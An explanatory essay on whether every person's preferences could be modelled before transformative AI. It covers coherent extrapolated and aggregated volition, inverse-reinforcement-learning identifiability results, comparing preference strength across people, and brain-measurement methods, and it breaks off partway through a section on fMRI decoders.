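# Could AI model the preferences of every living person before transformative AI, and what data would that take?

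## The proposal to learn what all of humanity wants

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend. Those ends usually come from a user, a company or a written set of rules. A few proposals would instead have a very powerful AI act on what humanity as a whole wants, which would require an account of the preferences of some eight billion people, meaning what each person would choose or rank higher. The powerful AI could work out these preferences itself once it exists, or people could do so before transformative AI arrives, using weaker AI and the instruments they already have. Transformative AI is AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of its arrival, which older writing often calls the singularity, differ by decades.

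A village can stand in for humanity. Its thousand adults are about to vote on a dam. Ana, a farmer, plans to vote yes because she believes the dam will end the spring floods. She does not know that the reservoir would cover her lower field.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Ana's case is similar. If she cares more about her field than about the floods, her volition is against the dam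 even though her vote is for it.

CEV covers more than missing facts, which are the easy case. Yudkowsky defines it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and also imagines that people had become more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. He grades these extrapolations by distance. Ana would accept the news about her field as soon as she heard it, so that extrapolation is short. It would be medium if she would reach the conclusion only after long education and argument, and long if her improved self's verdict would make no sense to her today. Two other things count against acting on an extrapolation: spread, which is how unpredictable its outcome is, and muddle, which is how much the person contradicts herself.

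The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes would matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. In the village, a hundred people who would lose their homes could outweigh six hundred who mildly like cheaper power. Yudkowsky was revising his view as he wrote, and later in the same essay he said the first version of the system might do without the exact rules of influence. Where people's wishes do not agree, the AI should leave matters alone. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited for the discussion site LessWrong,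 gives the example that nearly everyone may want a powerful AI not to kill them, but they need not agree on pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky would have the AI find out what humanity wants. He thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary computer program. A generally intelligent AI would have to learn to extrapolate people, starting from knowledge of each of them that "might include a complete readout of your brain-state" or, failing that, an approximate model of the mind. When a reader asked whether the method would collect the wishes of present and past humans as a data set and extend the trends, he answered that he meant a model of each individual mind, detailed enough to guess how more knowledge and more thought would change it. The essay does not explain how anyone would obtain a readout of every brain, but it hardly needs to, since it assumes a superintelligence is available.

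The same essay contains a much weaker requirement. Yudkowsky thought a whole population might be easier to predict than any one member of it. An approximate extrapolation might, for example, give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition, and this might be enough for what he called emergency first aid to civilisation. He thought even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might get some things right. This was a guess, and he gave no evidence for it. If it is right, the amount of data needed depends on what the AI will use the answer for. A ban on turning people into raw material requires very little knowledge of Ana, but a decision about her valley requires more.

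CEV's advocates would leave the modelling until later. According to LessWrong's article, the goal is too complicated for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine, and if such machines are twenty years away or less, the first one should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger. CEV would come afterwards, as a goal that rival groups could agree on in advance.

### The 2010 alternative

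Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the OpenCog system, thought that something simpler could be done sooner. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) first objected to extrapolating what people would want if they were the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky had imagined that Fred decides to kill a man out of hatred, but would repudiate the decision if he were the person he wished to be. Goertzel rewrote the passage so that Fred decides to marry Susie, out of motives he would also disown on reflection. Most people would see an AI that cancelled the wedding on those grounds as a menace. A person with inconsistent wishes could also grow into many different later selves, and an AI's answer would depend on how it averaged them. Goertzel also held that growing past one's own illusions is part of being human, so a machine that skips to the end of the process takes something away.

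His replacement, coherent aggregated volition or CAV, works from the goals and beliefs that people hold now. He treats the two together because a goal often makes sense only alongside a belief, as Ana's wish for a dam does alongside her belief about floods. CAV is a search for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria at once:

- logical consistency;
- compactness, so that a short description is better than a long one;
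- average similarity to the sets that the people in the population hold;
- the amount of evidence for the beliefs in it.

For the village, the search might return a set containing "no spring floods", "keep the fields" and the true outline of the reservoir, which together might support building an embankment that no villager had proposed. CAV therefore corrects some errors through the fourth criterion, but it does not include predicting what Ana would become.

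Goertzel admitted that the recipe leaves many choices open, and that people would argue over them. One of these, how to average across people, strongly affects what data CAV needs. Let s₁, s₂, …, s_N be the similarity of a candidate set to what each of N people holds. A plain average, (s₁ + … + s_N)/N, can be estimated from a random sample. Goertzel also allowed a power average, which raises each similarity to a power p, takes the mean, and then takes the p-th root. As p becomes strongly negative, the result approaches the similarity for the worst-served person, whom a sample will probably miss. Whether CAV needs a survey or a census therefore depends partly on a moral decision about how much the worst-served should count. Ed Porter, commenting under the post, objected that the four criteria ignore how much a goal matters to the person who holds it, so a desire that is vital to a minority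 could count for no more than a majority's whim. Goertzel agreed that a fuller version would have to deal with such questions.

He also had a small piece of evidence against CEV. In experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program, he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. He conceded that this process is not the same as CEV. His evidence covers only one method of repair in software, and he gave no figures.

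Goertzel thought that researchers could already try CAV on simple software agents. Applying it to the human population would have to wait until the brain was "well understood and non-invasively scannable", which he thought might come within a few decades if the projections of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others held. A commenter, whom Goertzel's reply identifies as Tim Tyler, asked what happens if intelligent machines arrive long before such scans. Goertzel answered that an AI with a general disposition to please people might develop the scanners itself. Tyler replied that this assumes a solution to the problem at issue. He was right, because somebody would already have had to give the machine a good enough idea of what pleases people. Goertzel's answer also means that under CAV, as under CEV, the machine would be built before the measurements were made.

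A commenter proposed a cheaper method in a later LessWrong discussion, *Which are the useful areas of AI study*, where a prospective doctoral student had asked what research would help. The commenter described finding humanity's volition as a problem of knowledge extraction. Researchers would interview a broad sample of humanity, build one or more theories to explain the interviewees' views, and then try to get the interviewees to approve the interpretation, repeating the process if necessary. When someone brought up Goertzel's brain scans, the same commenter doubted that they were the best way to get the answer, at least before the singularity.

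The student disagreed, arguing that two randomly chosen people from different cultures differ much less from each other than either does from who they would be with more knowledge and more time to think. If so, interviews would measure only the smaller difference. The proposer replied that extrapolation needs a starting point, which interviews could supply. Another participant preferred brain scans and well-crafted markets. Nobody in the thread had any data to show how large either difference is.

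The sign-off is the most original part of the plan, but a signature is informative only if the theory makes a claim that the signer might have rejected. Ana would sign a summary stating that she cares about her family's safety and her land, and so would most of the village, but nobody could predict her vote from it. The proposer also valued the consultation as a way of gaining humanity's consent to a compromise. The student answered that a sufficiently powerful AI needs nobody's consent. That is true, but people may still care whether anyone asked them. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to know that his own choices had played some part in the result, although he guessed that CEV could work without that.

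### Three different aims

These authors often write as if "knowing what people want" were one task. It is at least three.

The least demanding version is to estimate how preferences are distributed in a population. Suppose that 600 of the thousand people in a village favour building a dam. A pollster who questions a random hundred of them will come within about nine percentage points of the true share nineteen times out of twenty. If the village had eight billion people and the same share favoured the dam, the margin for a hundred interviews would still be just under ten points. The difficulty is getting a truly random sample and answers that mean the same thing everywhere, rather than the size of the population.

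Predicting what one person will answer is harder. A forecaster who knows the 60% figure can guess "yes" for everybody, and will be right about the 600 supporters and wrong about all 400 opponents. Accuracy about the total does not guarantee accuracy about individuals, or the reverse. A model that mistakes 100 supporters for opponents and 100 opponents for supporters gets the village total exactly right but 200 individuals wrong. A model whose only error is to mistake 100 opponents for supporters is right about 90% of individuals but puts support at 70%.

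The most demanding aim is to reproduce a mind. Whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. An emulation of Ana could read the engineers' plans, argue with her neighbours, and answer questions nobody had thought to ask her. Yudkowsky's model of each mind, detailed enough to show how the person would change, comes closer to this aim, but his figure of 78% to 82% fits the first aim, which needs only a distribution. CAV with a plain average also needs only a distribution, but of whole sets of goals and beliefs, so the pollster would have to learn a great deal about each person in the sample. The interview plan starts from a sample too, but its sign-off tests whether a theory fits the individual.

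### Which preference, and how to check a prediction

Even Ana alone has several kinds of preference to measure. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, for instance to an interviewer while her neighbours listen. Her revealed preference is what others infer from her conduct, such as her vote in a secret ballot or her purchase of land higher up the slope. The two can differ, and neither is simply the true one. People adjust what they say, and their conduct depends on what they believe and can afford as well as what they want, which limits what anyone can infer from it. Her reflective preference is what she would want after learning about the field and thinking it over. CAV mostly needs her current preferences, while CEV needs her reflective ones.

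Sometimes a person's preferences don't form a ranking. Ana may prefer the dam to an embankment, the embankment to moving the village, and moving the village to the dam. LessWrong's article notes that behavioural economists have produced such cycles in experiments, and it suggests fallbacks, such as asking which option the person would choose if offered all three. Different fallbacks may give different answers, so the result depends partly on who chose the procedure.

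At least for present preferences, a researcher can check a model against the person's own answers. The usual method today is a digital twin, a language model given data about one real person and told to answer as that person would. Suppose Ana answers fifty questions. The researcher gives the twin forty of her answers and holds back the other ten. The twin's score is the share of these held-out questions on which its answer matches hers. The researcher also needs to compare that score with the score from always guessing the majority's answer. If 95% of Ana's village wants a clean well, correctly predicting that she wants one doesn't show that the twin has captured anything specific to her.

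It also needs a comparison with Ana herself. People do not always repeat their answers when asked again later, and test-retest agreement measures how often they do. If Ana repeats eight of the ten answers and the twin matched seven, then the twin scored 70% outright and 88% relative to her own consistency. Published results may use either figure, and the second is higher unless people repeat every answer. A twin can also match Ana more often than she matches herself. If she randomly gives the opposite of her settled view one time in ten on yes-or-no questions, two rounds of her answers will agree 82% of the time, while a twin that always gives her settled view will match her 90% of the time.

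Researchers cannot check most reflective preferences this way. They can test the shortest extrapolations by showing Ana the map of the reservoir and asking her again. But they cannot hold out the answer she would give after fifty more years of thought, because she has not given it. High test-retest agreement does not help either, since Ana may vote for the dam every time she is asked only because she has not seen the map.

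## What theory says data can and cannot reveal about preferences

A model could predict every one of Ana's votes, including a vote for a dam, without showing whether she wants the dam. She might vote for it because she wants it, because she has misread the plans, or because she always votes as her brother does. Anyone who infers preferences from behavior has to decide how much of the behavior is error. Theorists ask whether preferences are identifiable, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Much of the recent work comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior.

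### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the most discouraging result in the field. They describe a person as two parts. The reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns wants into acts, including all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. Conduct is what the planner produces from the reward:

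p(R) = π

Here π, the policy, lists what the person does in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer could know this much. The imaginary observer would learn nothing from further watching and only has to infer p and R from π.

Behavior alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. In a model where a planner turns a reward function (the person's preferences) into behavior, any reward function can fit the observed behavior perfectly, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior anyway. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out either number.

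Take Marek, who is on a diet. On Monday he tells a friend that he wants to lose weight. On Friday a waiter wheels over the dessert trolley and he orders cheesecake, and on Saturday he says he regrets it. The observer knows all this and everything else Marek would ever do. Most people would say that he wants to be thinner, also likes cheesecake, and is weak in front of a trolley. Three stranger accounts fit him equally well:

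- Marek is perfectly rational. His reward is 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He wants to announce a diet on Monday, eat cheesecake on Friday and express regret on Saturday.
- Marek is indifferent. His reward is 0 everywhere, and his planner would produce the same conduct whatever the reward was.
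- Marek is anti-rational. His reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the lowest. He always does what he least wants to do.

The reward R_π gives 1 to each thing Marek does. The planner p_g picks the action with the highest reward, while p_π ignores its input and always does what Marek does. The pairs are then (p_g, R_π), (p_π, 0) and (−p_g, −R_π). The last pair produces the same behavior as the first because the two minus signs cancel.

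The choice between these accounts affects how to help him. A machine that followed the first account would bring him the cheesecake. Under the second, nothing it did would be better or worse for him. Under the third, it should do anything except bring the cheesecake, and under the ordinary account, it might ask the waiter to keep the dessert trolley away.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

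Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, would not rule out these three accounts, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann found that they are among the simplest available, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the account.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Marek's conduct is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit him also reproduce his conduct when the planner is run on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each strange account is close to this minimum because it consists of the million-bit program plus a brief instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does, then choose the highest".

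The ordinary account must also reproduce Marek's conduct, and it must specify how far each act falls short of what he wants, which may take a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's errors would have to get such differences right.

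This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. If Marek's brain contains something like a desire and something like a planner, the shortest description of his behavior might already describe both. The ordinary account would then be about as simple as the strange ones, but no simpler, so simplicity still would not favor it.

Another of their results, which does not need the conjecture, reverses both the reward and the planner in the ordinary account. Marek now wants to be fatter and dislikes cheesecake, but his planner works against these preferences, so he behaves exactly as before. The two minus signs add very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

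Armstrong and Mindermann also considered ways to exclude the strange accounts. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude them. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but it would allow mixtures in which, for example, Marek is perfectly rational at work and indifferent at home. One could also choose a programming language in which the ordinary account is very short, but then the result would depend on having already chosen that account.

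### What a perfect predictor would leave open

The theorem does not affect two of the three aims described earlier, estimating how a population would answer and predicting how one person would answer. Both concern π, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows. A digital twin could still match Ana on every held-out question. But CEV requires correcting her mistakes, and π does not show which of her acts are mistakes.

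*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the theorem, compares accounts of a person's preferences with scientific theories. If two scientific theories always make the same predictions, no evidence will change the odds between them, but this hardly matters because either will do for prediction. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also always make the same predictions, yet call for opposite actions. An observer who starts with 90% confidence in one of these accounts will still have 90% after any amount of data.

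Hedging between possible rewards gives a machine little protection. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever the machine does, at least one reward it cannot rule out would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Looking inside the person's head helps only up to a point. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same act.

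Even a complete brain recording or a whole brain emulation would need interpretation to show whether Alice wants to win or lose. Suppose that in one version of her decision procedure, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. A printout of the procedure might show which she wants, but only because it includes labels such as "chance of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so somebody has to decide which activity represents winning, and whether some other activity is a want, a habit or a mistake. Researchers who train brain decoders on people's reports about themselves take their labels from those reports.

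An emulation might offer a way around the problem. One could define what Ana wants as what she would choose when rested, informed and free to take her time, then run the emulation under those conditions to find out. This needs no separate planner and reward, and is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But somebody must choose the conditions, including which facts she hears, in what order, and who argues with her. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, some of their participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. An emulated Ana might be just as easy to sway, in which case the choice of conditions would partly determine her preferences.

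### If people are nearly rational

Most researchers in IRL avoid the strange accounts by assuming from the start that people usually do what is best for them, with some noise. A common version is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, Q(a) is the total future reward she can expect from it, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best one.

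*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what remains ambiguous under this assumption. Errors help an observer, because how often a person picks her second and third choices shows how close they come to her first. Someone who never errs reveals what she ranks first but usually not how she ranks the rest. If people are Boltzmann-rational, unlimited data about their behavior would determine how they rank every possible course of action, as long as their surroundings stay the same.

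Two kinds of ambiguity remain, and both can matter when circumstances change. The first is about timing. An account of Ana's preferences can add some pleasure on the day she sows her beans and subtract it at the next step, adjusted for the delay, without changing which plans she prefers. This works only if the adjustment matches the rate at which she discounts the future.

The other concerns luck. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%. In one account, Ana's reward for sowing is 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. In another, it is 4 and 6. Both average 5, so if leaving the field fallow is worth 4.5, both predict that she will sow equally often. If the climate then changes and the chance of rain rises to 90%, sowing is worth 9 in the first account and 4.2 in the second, so it is still better than leaving the field fallow only in the first. Skalse and Abate found no general guarantee that a reward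 learned in one environment will serve in another. This is a problem for any plan to learn people's preferences before transformative AI, which would by definition change their circumstances a great deal.

Economists have met the same problem separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains that noisy choices reveal only differences in value between the options in a given situation. One trivial reward function always fits perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is a noisy version of the perfectly rational Marek. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, such as zero for doing nothing. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data exactly, but its predictions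 about new conditions may be wrong.

Experiments are better than anchors where they are possible. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her reward up to a constant. How Ana acts in wet and dry decades would distinguish between the two accounts of her beans. But the proof assumes that she is rational in the way the model specifies. Without such an assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe.

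*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another favourable case. One widely used IRL method recovers the reward up to a constant if people care only about the situations they are in, the result of each action is certain, and some technical conditions hold. The ambiguity returns if people also care about the actions themselves, as many do, for example when they object to lying whatever the consequences.

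An observer may not need to know the whole reward, because Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits the data. They also describe how Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to make recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers usually know their destination and want to reach it quickly, so a rough assumption about their rationality does little harm.

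### When the model of human error is wrong

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Skalse and Abate found that some wrong assumptions cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but that even a slightly wrong discount rate or model of how actions lead to results can cause very large ones.

The discount rate shows why. Suppose Ana has no preference between a benefit worth 10 now and an orchard that will bear fruit in thirty years. If each year of delay takes 5% off the value for her, the orchard must be worth about 47 to her when it bears. An observer who assumes 3% will put it at about 25, underestimating its value to her by nearly half. People may not even have a single rate. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL assumes a constant rate, while much behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over short delays and less steeply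 over long ones.

These results describe how bad the errors can be, but measuring the typical error takes experiments. Skalse and Abate cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, and that the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychology therefore helps, though Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to produce an entirely correct model.

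Newer theory models particular kinds of error. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people give a choice only as much attention as is worth the effort. In the simplest version of the model, an economist can infer from people's choices how much effort attention takes and one part of what they want, even if their beliefs are mistaken and unknown to the economist. The economist can recover only certain features of the other part without knowing what people believed beforehand. In Ana's case, the economist would need to find out what she thinks the reservoir will cover.

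*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who plan only some steps ahead. It does not treat the reward it learns as the true one or apply it to changed surroundings. This is sensible, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would need a reward that could be treated as true and applied to changed surroundings.

### Comparing how strongly two people want something

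CEV weighs the strength of people's wishes, so it needs a common scale, which choices do not provide. Adding a constant to someone's reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change any of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this ambiguity unproblematic, which is right as long as we don't need to compare people.

Choices don't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, which is a serious problem when combining two people's preferences. Suppose Ana gets 1 point if the village rejects a dam, and her neighbour Boris gets 2 if the village builds it. The total favours building. If all of Ana's rewards were ten times larger, she would still make the same choices, but the total would be 10 to 2 against building. Neither person's choices can show which version is right.

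According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, a person whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions has a utility scale on which the gaps between outcomes can be compared. But each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so observing how people gamble does not reveal whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

The noise in people's choices can't by itself show who cares more, because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β (how steadily a person chooses) and Q (how much they value an option). If Ana picks her preferred option 73% of the time and Boris picks his 95% of the time, the gap in βQ between the options is about 1 for her and 2.9 for him. Boris may care about three times as much, or he may care exactly as much and choose three times as steadily. Skalse and Abate's theorem takes β as given, and assuming the same β for everybody means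 assuming that steadier people care more.

Language model developers already face this problem because they train on pooled ratings from many people. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) treats the average of users' utilities as the learning target, and in the simplest case only the direction of that average affects the trained model. Doubling everyone's utility therefore has no effect, but doubling one user's utility usually changes the direction, so the average is meaningful only once someone has put the users on a common scale.

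Pooling people's ratings involves a choice about how to compare their scales, even when that choice isn't discussed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled ratings of unrepresentative contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining those ratings, not society's preferences. The standard method can behave like a Borda count, a voting system that awards points for each option's place in each voter's ranking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats comparisons of utility between people as a disputed assumption.

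One convention that can fill the gap is to stretch everyone's scale so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. This would give a man who barely minds how things turn out the same range as a woman who minds desperately. Some people will think that fair, but it is a moral rule about how to count people, and more data about the two of them would not establish it. Goertzel's CAV needs no such rule only because it leaves out how strong preferences are, which was Porter's objection to it.

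### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing this problem by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about which wants are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. For example, one might assume that what people choose from a dessert trolley is weaker evidence of what they want than what they say the next morning. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions, which a machine could also use.

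It is less clear how far people share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Probably almost everyone would accept that people do not generally want the opposite of what they pursue, which rules out the anti-rational Marek. Fewer would agree on whether a woman who gives up her career for her parents is fulfilling a wish or yielding to pressure. People also disagree about the assumptions that would settle her case, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave open how few assumptions would be enough.

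For eight billion people, learning one model of human error and reusing it would take much less work than learning a separate model for each person. Researchers could study people in tasks where the reward is obvious, learn how they act on it, and apply that model where the reward is unknown. Parts of this approach work in narrow settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and used that assumption to infer what they believed about where to aim. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps.

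Reusing the planner requires two more assumptions. People must err about dams in the same way as they err in the tasks, and Ana must err in the same way as the average person. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the second is easy to check, because a bias is hard to measure in one person even when it is clear in a sample. Mistakes from assuming everyone has the average bias need not cancel out across a population. If poor people take money early because they need it, a shared discount rate would make all of them appear to care less about the future than they do.

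Asking people what they want is the other obvious remedy, but formally it adds nothing, because speech is also behavior. Marek has already told his friend that he wants to lose weight, and the three strange accounts cover that statement as well as the cheesecake. An answer is evidence of what someone wants only if we assume that people's answers are mostly true. That is also a normative assumption, but it is unusually easy to accept, and it lets people speak for themselves.

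Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, argue that even an unlimited passive record of someone's life may not identify the action they prefer, while reliable direct statements can. Sincere statements aren't always reliable, however. Ana's answer about the dam, for example, rests on a mistake. Asking doesn't put people's preferences on a common scale either, since two people who both answer "nine out of ten" may mean different things by it.

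Questions can also be about the planner. An interviewer could ask Marek whether Friday's cheesecake was a mistake, and his answer would be more direct evidence of his errors than observing him on any number of further Fridays. Experiments in which people confirm or reject a summary of their values also depend on trusting what people say. Marek might call the cheesecake a mistake on Saturday, then say the next Friday that his regret was only guilt, and somebody would still have to decide which answer to believe.

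## Brain measurement with scanners, implants and wiring maps

Speech and behavior leave doubt about what a person wants, which is a reason to look at the brain that produces them. Yudkowsky wrote of a complete readout of each person's brain state, and Goertzel of waiting until scanners could supply one without surgery. No existing instrument can produce such a readout. Researchers can map the wiring of dead tissue in great detail, record from a tiny share of a living person's brain cells through an implant, or measure the whole living brain from outside, which lumps huge numbers of cells together.

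The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Each passes signals to thousands of others through contacts called synapses.

### Wiring maps

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers remove the tissue, preserve it with chemicals, set it in resin and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two cells into one or losing a fibre halfway.

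The best-known complete map of an adult brain is of a female fruit fly and has 139,255 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports around 130 million synapses and explains that fly researchers first corrected the map for the neurons that interested them, then teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers. The whole effort took six years, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the McGovern Institute's set of interviews with brain researchers at MIT. The images of an adult fly's brain fill about 106 terabytes, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, and would fit on a shelf of ordinary hard disks.

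One model built on this map comes fairly close to modelling a preference, the fly's liking for sugar. A group at Berkeley built it in 2024 by giving every neuron the same simple rule: add up the incoming signals, fire at a threshold, then reset. When they switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread through the network to a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding cells in live flies. Some predictions held and some did not, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

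According to the same article, the map does not measure signal strength at each synapse, how synapses change with learning, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine floods the system. These gaps matter for preferences. Hungry flies often choose cooler places and well-fed flies warmer ones, according to the most thorough recent review of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), but a wiring map does not show whether the fly was hungry. Even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a habit of turning left, so one fly's map does not represent flies in general.

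Wiring maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) combined a wiring map of part of a mouse's brain with recordings made while the mouse was alive. Over 14 sessions, each with about 84 minutes of video, the mouse watched film clips, sports footage and moving patterns from a treadmill while a microscope recorded an estimated 75,909 of its neurons. The researchers then removed that part of its brain, about a cubic millimetre, and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, watching the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices at a resolution of about four nanometres. The resulting two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images contain more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

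This dataset lets researchers compare what a neuron responds to with what it is connected to. Because it covers part of the visual system, researchers can use it to study how the mouse sees, but not to work out whether the mouse liked any of the films.

The human counterpart is a cubic millimetre of cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons had to remove some healthy tissue to reach the source of her seizures. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps its roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021), Google's announcement of an early version, gives the size of the data as 1.4 petabytes and the resolution as, again, four nanometres. People had checked only a few hundred of the cells by publication, according to Scientific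 American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*.

The fragment is about a millionth of a brain. At the same data density, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues mention software that compresses such images up to 128 times, which would reduce that to about 11,000 petabytes for one person. Storage may get cheaper, but the method would still require removing the brain and slicing it. Any data it provides on living people's preferences would therefore have to come from small pieces of tissue that a surgeon had to remove anyway.

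### Implants

Implants record from only a very small part of a living brain. The usual devices pick up at most about 1,000 neurons at a time, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind the emulation report. That is roughly one neuron in 86 million. The electrodes also damage some of the tissue they pass through, which limits how many a surgeon can put in.

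Few people have an implanted brain-computer interface. Neuralink, the best-known maker, reported 12 people with its implant in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Other companies and university groups have their own patients, but the devices are still experimental and go mostly to people with paralysis, for whom the benefit can justify brain surgery.

The implants mostly decode intended movement, including the movements of speech. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease. When he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into text from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with about 97% of the words correct. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded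 sentences that four participants only imagined saying, with at best about three words in four correct. The researchers also tried a safeguard that kept the system locked until the user thought of a password.

Implants greatly help people who cannot speak, but as a way to learn what someone wants, they have the same limits as speech or writing. If Ana were paralysed, an implant would let her say that she is voting for the dam, but it would not correct her mistake about her lower field.

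### Decoders that need no surgery

A decoder is a model that turns recorded brain activity into text, images or choices. The most striking decoders that work without surgery use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as neurons become active. These changes take several seconds to appear, and each point in the image is typically a cube two or three millimetres wide. At the cell density of the human fragment, such a cube holds about 0.5 to 1.5 million cells.

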